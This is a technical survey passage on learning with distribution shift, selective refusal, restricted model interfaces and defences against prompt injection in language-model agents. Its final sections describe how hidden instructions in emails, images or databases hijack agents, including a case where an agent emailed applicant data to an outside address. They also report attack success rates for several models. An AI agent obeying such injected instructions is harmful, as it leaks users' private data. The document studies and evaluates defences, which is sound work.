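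Neither kind of refusal protects against a change in the correct labels. If every label flips but the inputs stay the same, a TDS learner must accept and will be wrong about nearly everything. The guarantee for noisy or changed labels therefore includes $\lambda$, the combined error from the discrepancy bound. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that some such term is unavoidable.

Their main test compares moments, which are averages of products of up to $k$ input values. It works if the true rule lies everywhere between two polynomials of degree at most $k$ whose squared difference is small on average under the source. The squared difference is itself a polynomial, so if enough moments match, it is also small on average under the target. The true rule then stays close to both polynomials on average under the target, and a polynomial fitted to the training labels remains accurate.

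Comparing moments takes far fewer samples than checking that two distributions are identical, which requires a number exponential in the dimension. It is still a large computation for images, since 3,072 pixel values have about 3.7 trillion moments of degree up to four. It can also raise false alarms. The average value of a corner pixel is one of the moments, so the test rejects when the corners turn yellow, even if no classifier in the class uses that pixel.

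### Turning a rejection into a selector

A PQ learner can easily serve as a TDS learner by rejecting the whole target whenever its selector refuses too many target inputs. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved the converse, that a TDS learner can be used for PQ learning, provided that it works for every source distribution. This direction seems much harder because rejecting the whole target does not show which inputs are unfamiliar.

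The method runs the TDS learner on the source and target. If the learner accepts, its classifier is accurate on the target, and the selector can accept everything. If it often rejects, it treats $m$ target inputs differently from $m$ source inputs, which it nearly always accepts. Swapping the source inputs for target inputs one at a time lowers the chance of acceptance by at least 0.003 in total, so at least one of the $m$ swaps must lower it by $0.003/m$ or more on average. Holding the other $m-1$ inputs fixed at suitable values turns the learner into a test of a single input. This test is very weak. With $m=1{,}000$, its chance of acceptance may differ between source and target inputs by only about one in a million.

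Boosting can usually combine many weak tests into a strong one. Here it can stall, because the TDS learner might accept the data after boosting reweights them. The learner would then output a classifier that is accurate on the reweighted target but perhaps not on the real one, and boosting would have no new test to continue with.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues divide the input space into regions instead. The weak test sends each input one way or the other, and the method runs the TDS learner again on the source and target inputs that reach each region. It stops dividing a region in any of three cases:

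- **The TDS learner accepts.** The selector accepts the region and uses the classifier that the learner returned for it.
- **Hardly any source inputs arrive.** The selector refuses the region, which adds little to the refusals on the source.
- **Hardly any target inputs arrive.** The selector accepts the region with an arbitrary answer, since mistakes there add little to the target error.

After enough levels, each remaining region contains almost only source inputs or almost only target inputs, so the method can treat it in the same way. Suppose each refused region $R$ satisfies $\Pr_D[R]\le\varepsilon\Pr_Q[R]$. The regions do not overlap, so their target probabilities sum to at most 1, and the selector refuses at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of source inputs. The target error is at most about $2\varepsilon$, one $\varepsilon$ from the arbitrary answers and one from the returned classifiers.

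The number of levels is of order $m^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, or about 4.6 million for $m=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, ignoring constants. A polynomial number of levels is enough to show that the two problems are about equally hard, but using this many would be far too slow in practice.

### Hard without assumptions, easy with queries

The equivalence implies that rejecting a whole dataset can be as hard as refusing individual inputs. Kalai and Kanade had shown that PQ learning is as hard as reliable learning, where the labels may be arbitrary and the learner must find a rule that almost never answers "yes" wrongly. The rule must also miss only slightly more "yes" examples than the best classifier in the class that never makes that mistake.

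Conjunctions, which are rules such as "whiskers and no hooves", are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but can be hard to learn reliably. A DNF formula is a list of conjunctions that labels an example "yes" if any one of them is true. If a DNF formula with 20 conjunctions labels the data correctly, one of the 20 must cover at least a twentieth of the "yes" examples and none of the "no" examples. A reliable learner for conjunctions would find a rule that does almost as well. Removing the examples it covers and repeating about 92 times would leave 1% of the "yes" examples uncovered. An efficient reliable learner for conjunctions would therefore give an efficient learner for DNF formulas, something researchers have sought for decades.

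A similar argument applies to linear classifiers, which theorists call halfspaces. A reliable learner for halfspaces could learn intersections of halfspaces, where several linear conditions must all hold. As of May 2026, no efficient method was known for learning DNF formulas or intersections of even two halfspaces. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October, so the lack of a known method is weaker evidence of hardness than it once was.

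Klivans, Patel and colleagues also show that halfspaces become easy if the learner can query the labels of inputs it chooses (membership queries) before it receives the target. For a halfspace through the origin, let $w$ be the unit vector perpendicular to its boundary. The learner queries the labels of random Gaussian points, flips the sign of those labelled "no", and averages all the points. The components along the boundary cancel out, so rescaling the average gives an estimate $\hat w$ of $w$.

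If the estimate $\hat w$ is within $\gamma/3$ of $w$, the scores $\hat w\cdot x$ and $w\cdot x$ differ by at most $\gamma/3$ for any input $x$ of length 1. The learner answers only when $\hat w\cdot x$ is at least $2\gamma/3$ away from zero. The two scores then have the same sign, so every answer is correct whatever the target is.

If the source inputs all lie very close to the boundary, the learner will refuse to answer any of them. To prevent this, the algorithm rescales the space so that a reasonable share of the source inputs lie clear of the boundary, learns to answer those, and repeats this on the rest. In 3,072 dimensions, it needs at most about 65,000 rounds to leave no more than 0.5% of the training inputs unanswered.

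One query about a photograph with the corner pixel repainted would be enough. But the halfspace algorithm queries random points, and random images would look like noise, which nobody could label as a cat or a dog.

### Fast methods for well-behaved training data

Without queries, efficient methods need assumptions about the source inputs but none about the target inputs. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners for several classes. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended these results to many more classes by requiring only the average gap between the two polynomials to be small, rather than the average squared gap. The method looks for polynomials that are much larger on target inputs than on source inputs with the same predicted label, and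 it declines to answer on the inputs responsible.

In the table, $p$ is the number of input values. The PQ results are for a fixed error and refusal rate.

| Class | Source inputs | What the learner may refuse | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave | Whole target | Polynomial in $p$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Whole target | $p^{O(\log 1/\varepsilon)}$ |
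| Functions of a fixed number of halfspaces | Log-concave | Single inputs | Polynomial in $p$ |
| DNF formulas with $s$ conjunctions | Uniform bits | Single inputs | $p^{O(\log^2 s)}$ |
| Sigmoid networks with one hidden layer | Bounded, without heavy tails | Whole target | Polynomial in $p$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |

Log-concave distributions include bell curves and uniform distributions over convex shapes. The last row comes from *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025), which gave the first efficient TDS learners for neural networks. The result assumes bounded labels and network weights. For more general networks, the running time has a factor exponential in $k^{1.5}\,2^{t-1}/\varepsilon$, where $k$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer and $t$ is the depth. With ten units, depth 2 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this factor is about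 $2^{632}$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

TDS learning can take much longer than ordinary learning, even when the training inputs are uniformly random bits. For monotone functions of $p$ bits, where turning a bit on never changes the answer from "yes" to "no", ordinary learning from such inputs takes time exponential in about $\sqrt p$. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan prove that any TDS learner for these functions needs time exponential in $p$.

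*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) adapts Rejectron's search into a practical warning system. The system trains classifiers to agree on source data and disagree on target data, and treats unusually high disagreement as a sign of harmful shift.

### The price of refusing

A selector may refuse most of the inputs that people need it for. The share of target inputs it refuses is at most the share of source inputs it refuses plus the total variation distance between source and target. This distance is the largest difference between the probability of any set of inputs under the source and its probability under the target. If half of the target photographs have a yellow corner, the distance is 50 percentage points, and if all of them do, it is 100 points and the limit is vacuous. Refusals can also become common without new kinds of input. Under the earlier shift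 to a cheaper camera, a selector that refuses blurred photographs would refuse 1% of the source but half of the target.

Refusals can still be useful. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019. It could not diagnose COVID-19, but a cluster of refused scans could eventually alert doctors to the disease. They also warn that refusals may fall mainly on one group of people. Commercial programs that classified gender from photographs were very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because developers had trained them on light-skinned ones. In such cases, Goldwasser and colleagues recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning at all.

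*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) assigns a fixed penalty to each refusal instead of limiting errors and refusals separately. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for a refusal, refusing is better whenever the chance of error is above 10%. If the penalty for a refusal is 0.6, guessing is better on every yes/no question, even when the learner has no information about the input.

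Refusing can have worse consequences when a system acts over many steps, because stopping leaves the task unfinished, even though it avoids further mistakes. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's sequence of actions, and lets the system stop when conditions become unfamiliar.

Language models can decline by saying that they do not know, but this comes with no PQ guarantee. In 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini declined 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini still answered almost as many correctly, 22% compared with 24% for o4-mini. The same year, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 language models on questions that a model should decline, such as those with no known answer or with missing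 information. They found that training models to reason made them worse at declining, by 24% on average.

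## What a narrow interface does against attacks and shifted data

VISTA's reasoner never sees the photograph. The design also depends on refusals, because its sensor declines any query that requires more than looking at the photograph. Ye and colleagues' bound for this design is vacuous even on familiar data. A restricted interface might still help when the input is hostile or unfamiliar, and two guarantees of this kind have short proofs.

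### When the transcript cannot change

Suppose the sensor's reply to any query is the same for every version of the input in the perturbation set $U(x)$. The reasoner then gets the same first reply whichever version the attacker submits, so it sends the same second query, gets the same second reply, and ends with the same answer. If the reasoner makes random choices, the attacker cannot change the probability of any answer.

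This argument doesn't depend on the number of bits. If the sensor replies only with the hidden-string classifier's output, the interface passes one bit per photograph, and an attacker who knows the string can flip that bit every time. A sensor that rounds each of 3,072 values to $+1$ or $-1$ can pass 3,072 bits, yet if the original values are all $+1$ or $-1$, shifting each by less than 1 changes none of the bits. A designer therefore has to prove that the sensor itself is robust. Randomised smoothing can certify yes/no replies one at a time, but the guarantee for the whole dialogue is no stronger than the guarantee for its least robust reply, and a certified reply may still be wrong.

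The same reasoning applies to some changes in the data. If transcripts, questions and labels have the same joint distribution in source and target, the reasoner's error rate is the same in both, however much the photographs differ. When the sensor's replies do not depend on the corner pixel, the reasoner cannot learn the corner-pixel rule, so yellow corners do not raise its error rate. If the replies carried even one bit about the corner, the reasoner could learn the rule.

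A narrow interface can also hide a harmful shift. In the earlier example, all the cats and none of the dogs lie on a sofa in the source, but half of each do in the target. If the sensor reports only whether the animal is on a sofa, the reasoner's error rises from 0 to 50%. Comparing transcripts would not reveal the shift, because half of them record a sofa in both distributions.

### Counting the transcripts an attacker can reach

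The second guarantee concerns a specific failure, such as an agent sending out a private file. Suppose that the attacker can produce only transcripts from a fixed list of at most $2^b$. Suppose also that each transcript on the list, if fixed in advance, causes the failure with probability at most $p$. This probability is over things the attacker does not control, such as the user's request and the reasoner's random choices. Adding up the separate chances gives

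$$\Pr[\text{some reachable transcript causes the failure}]\le 2^b p.$$

With $b=20$ and $p=10^{-9}$, the bound is about 0.001. It holds even if the attacker sees the request and the random choices before picking a transcript, because it covers every transcript on the list at once.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies this argument to analysts who consult the same test data repeatedly. An analyst who has received $k$ bits of results can have seen at most $2^k$ different sets of results, so the chance that the next result is misleading grows by at most a factor of $2^k$. With 1,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a predictor's measured error is off by more than 10 percentage points at about four in a billion. After 20 bits of feedback, the bound rises to about 0.4%.

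*A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020) makes the same count for algorithms that process a long stream of data while an adversary chooses each item after seeing the earlier outputs. A deterministic adversary's choices depend only on those outputs, so there are no more streams to guard against than there are output sequences. The designer then makes the failure probability small enough to offset the number of sequences. This is practical because the resources these algorithms need grow at most logarithmically as the allowed failure probability shrinks. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) presents the method similarly. Trained networks have no comparably efficient way to make failures a billion times rarer.

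The guarantee is useless for ordinary classification. A fixed transcript leads a deterministic reasoner to a fixed answer, and if half of all photographs show cats, that answer is wrong for half of them. So $p$ is one half, and the bound reaches 100% once the attacker can choose between two transcripts. The classifier's 1% error on ordinary photographs can't be used as $p$, because it measures how often the transcript that a photograph naturally produces leads to a mistake. The guarantee suits rare disasters that hardly any transcript should cause.

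Even then, the number of transcripts grows quickly with the number of rounds. An interface with 24 rounds of yes, no or refusal allows $2.8\times10^{11}$ transcripts, so the bound is uninformative unless $p$ is below about $3.5\times10^{-12}$. A bound of 1% would require a $p$ of $3.5\times10^{-14}$.

The reasoner is easier to test when there are few possible transcripts. Testers can give it transcripts drawn uniformly at random from the list instead of using photographs, because the sum of the failure probabilities is the number of transcripts times the average probability. For 20 bits, three billion trials without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the average is below $10^{-9}$, which is enough for the bound of 0.001. For the 24-round interface, a bound of 1% would take about 85 trillion trials. If the reasoner is deterministic and the request is known, about a million runs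 can check every 20-bit transcript. Free text has too many possible values to check this way, since one reply of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{94}$.

### Networks trained to compress their inputs

Neither guarantee follows from low capacity alone, so a network that keeps little information about its input could be as easy to fool as any other. The information bottleneck is a training method that produces such networks. It rewards a network's internal representation $Z$ for information about the label $Y$ and penalises information about the input $X$, by minimising

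$$-I(Z;Y)+\beta\,I(Z;X),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means stronger compression. In 2020 Fischer and Alemi reported that networks trained with a version of this objective could resist attacks better than adversarially trained networks, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) tested such networks with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. On handwritten digits, they first used a one-step attack that could shift every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A shift that large can turn every image the same grey, so any classifier could only guess among the ten digits. Some networks scored well above 10%, so the attack must have missed perturbations that would have fooled them. A 40-step attack with shifts of at most 0.2 brought accuracy down to zero once they restarted it from enough random points.

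Korshunova and colleagues attribute the earlier results to masked gradients. The loss surface was nearly flat around many images, so its gradient gave the attack no useful direction even though misclassified images were within reach. On CIFAR-10, some undefended networks beat the 45.8% robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network under a standard 20-step attack. A stronger combination of attacks reduced the undefended networks' accuracy to 0% and the best bottleneck network's to 15.8%. Results varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seed, so Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks help. By 2024, adversarial training had reached about 74% in a similar test.

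They also built a problem where the ideal compressed representation is obvious. The sign of one feature always gives the label, so that one bit is enough for perfect accuracy. Typical values of this feature are far from zero. A second feature lies between $-1$ and 1 and has the right sign 90% of the time. The network they trained with a bottleneck still made some use of the second feature, so shifting that feature by 1 could fool it.

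The objective itself has a blind spot, which Pensia and colleagues point out. Mutual information stays the same if someone rescales the input, so the objective contains no notion of a small perturbation. Shrinking one input value a thousandfold makes it a thousand times easier to attack, but the optimal compressed features keep using it exactly as before. Pensia and colleagues add a penalty on sensitivity, measured by the Fisher information

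$$\Phi(Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\nabla_x\ln p(Z\mid x)\bigr\|^2,$$

which is large when a slight change in the input greatly changes the distribution of the features. For linear features $Z=AX$ plus standard Gaussian noise, it is the sum of the squared entries of $A$.

They prove that low sensitivity implies limited information, but the converse is false. For example, a yes/no feature whose probability follows an S-shaped curve in the input never carries more than one bit, but its sensitivity grows without limit as the curve gets steeper. The penalty made classifiers more robust in their experiments, but it is an average over inputs, so it does not give a worst-case guarantee either.

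### VISTA on misleading photographs

Ye and colleagues tested VISTA on SpuriVerse, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions built around misleading cues that had caused models to fail. They also used MMVP, which tests basic visual details that models often miss, and a sample of everyday questions from SeedBench. The table gives accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This model serves as VISTA's sensor, and in the end-to-end rows it answers the questions itself.

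| System | SpuriVerse | MMVP | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, direct answer | 37.5% | 51.3% | 75.3% |
| End-to-end, written reasoning first | 47.4% | 52.7% | 77.6% |
| End-to-end, reinforcement learning | 44.5% | 53.3% | 78.0% |
| VISTA, untrained reasoner | 46.3% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| VISTA, trained reasoner | 53.8% | 50.0% | 76.4% |

On SpuriVerse, VISTA scores 16.3 points higher than direct answers but only 6.4 points higher than the best end-to-end result. Asking the vision-language model to reason in writing before answering raises its score by 9.9 points. Training the reasoner also matters, since untrained VISTA does slightly worse than the model that reasons in writing. Training the end-to-end model by reinforcement learning on the same 641 questions used for VISTA's reasoner lowered its accuracy on SpuriVerse by about three points.

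Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of refusals by letting the sensor answer every query. Accuracy on SpuriVerse fell from 53.8% to 51.4% with the trained reasoner and from 46.3% to 43.2% with the untrained one. With about 1,200 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could account for part of these differences. On SeedBench, removing refusals raised accuracy by about one point with the trained reasoner and two with the untrained one. Refusals also block helpful cues, which are common in everyday photographs. They lengthen the dialogue too, from 6.0 to 7.3 rounds on SpuriVerse with the trained reasoner.

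The sensor matters at least as much as the interface. When Ye and colleagues switched a reasoner trained with a Qwen sensor to a Llama sensor it had never used, its accuracy on SpuriVerse fell from 53.8% to 47.8%. The reasoner's unfamiliarity with the new sensor may not be the main reason, because a reasoner trained with the Llama sensor reached only 46.5% with it. When the first reasoner used a third sensor, Gemma 3, it scored 43.9% on SpuriVerse. That was five points more than Gemma 3 scored alone, but on SeedBench the pair scored five points less than Gemma 3 alone.

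Human reviewers then examined 100 questions that VISTA had got wrong and traced 56% of the errors to the sensor, which had misread the photograph or mishandled a query, and 28% to the reasoner. In a separate sample of queries, reviewers thought the sensor should have refused 14% of those it answered. Good queries from the reasoner can sometimes make up for a bad sensor. In one case the sensor repeatedly reported two people in a photograph because it counted sculptures as people, and the reasoner detected the mistake through a query about the number of sculptures.

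Reviewers also compared the written reasoning on 30 SpuriVerse questions. VISTA's reasoning was free of the misleading cue in 23 cases, compared with 13 for the end-to-end model. This suggests that the design reduces reliance on some natural cues. But nobody altered the photographs to fool the system, so the experiments do not measure resistance to an attacker. An attacker could target the sensor, which is an ordinary vision-language model.

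An attacker could also put written instructions in a photograph. VISTA's sensor is instructed to transcribe any text in an image, so the reasoner may receive the attacker's instructions word for word. A tighter limit on reply length would not reliably help, because a harmful instruction can be short.

### Restricting what data can do

Language-model agents face this problem whenever they read emails, web pages or files written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in such content, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. Some defences restrict what the data can cause the agent to do, without limiting the number of bits that pass.

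CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside data, and it writes a short program setting out the steps to take. The quarantined model reads the outside data, for example to summarise a document, but cannot use any tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its origin. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the models may not be enough, because an attacker could still change the data that goes into a correctly chosen action. CaMeL therefore checks each tool call against rules, such as one against sending private data to someone not allowed to read it. According to *SPA* (2026), the earlier system f-secure also kept outside data away from the planner but did not check the inputs to every tool call.

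This applies the first guarantee to the agent's plan instead of its answer. A document cannot add a step to the program, whatever it contains, but it can still affect which of the program's existing branches the agent takes.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this protection when several agents work together. Each of five language models faced 949 tasks with hidden instructions. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. Two older models accounted for most of the successes, with rates of 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to their target, have worked against every leading model in a large public competition.

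All the attacks that still worked exploited the same weakness in how agents passed messages to each other. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for data on job applicants and pasted a summary into its instructions to a third. The message included an instruction that an attacker had planted in the database. The third agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and emailed the data to an outside address, even though each agent had kept to its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately, after which none of the attacks succeeded. The guarantee still depends on correct labels, and the interpreter can miss untrusted data that affects a value only indirectly, through a condition in the program.

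The protection makes agents less useful. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Passing instructions and data separately lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. When a search returns something unexpected, a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program and can't add a step as an ordinary agent would.

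*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence in which the model that decides what to do receives outside data only as numbers, yes/no values or choices from a fixed list. The paper compares agents with and without this defence on three tasks, using one fixed attack per task.

| Agent | What the deciding model receives from untrusted text | Tasks completed without / with defence | Attacks successful without / with defence |
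|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Meeting scheduling | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Bug fixing | Type of bug, files and line numbers | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce performance on tasks where a few numbers captured the relevant information. Bug reports often explain the problem in words, and the bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often without that text.

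The defence restricts the type of data more than the amount. An integer of unlimited size could encode any text, so the defence works only if the deciding model treats numbers as numbers. Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of lists so that attackers cannot use them to spell out a message. In the shopping agent, the amount of data is small too, because the agent uses only the median of each score. For a given product page and number of reviews, there are at most 441 combinations, so a tester can try them all.

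An agent can also read outside text freely if it loses its dangerous tools when it does so. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives computer-checked proofs for this approach. The proofs compare an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys instructions in the data. The agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. Dongol proves that, whatever the plan, an agent is secure in this sense if it loses every tool an injected instruction could use when it first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injected instruction triggers only one tool call, that nothing restores the tools later, that secrets do not affect when the model obeys injected instructions, and that the attacker does not see when messages arrive.

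Small changes to the design can break the guarantee. If the agent removes the tools shortly after reading an untrusted email, an injected instruction can trigger a tool call before the removal. Asking the user to approve each message may not help if the approval covers the act of sending but not the content, because an injected instruction can then make the agent send something private. Even if the approval covers the exact content, the attacker can still learn from the timing of the reply whether a secret matches the approved text.

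An agent that is not allowed to use any tools is trivially secure by this definition, so Dongol notes that designers must check separately whether the agent can still do its job. For example, an agent that has to reply to an email after reading it cannot do so if it has lost the ability to send.

False data can pass through all these designs. Even if the deciding model never sees outside text, an injected instruction can corrupt the answers the quarantined model returns. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their defence does not prevent deception. An attacker who writes more than half of a product's reviews can push both median scores to 10.
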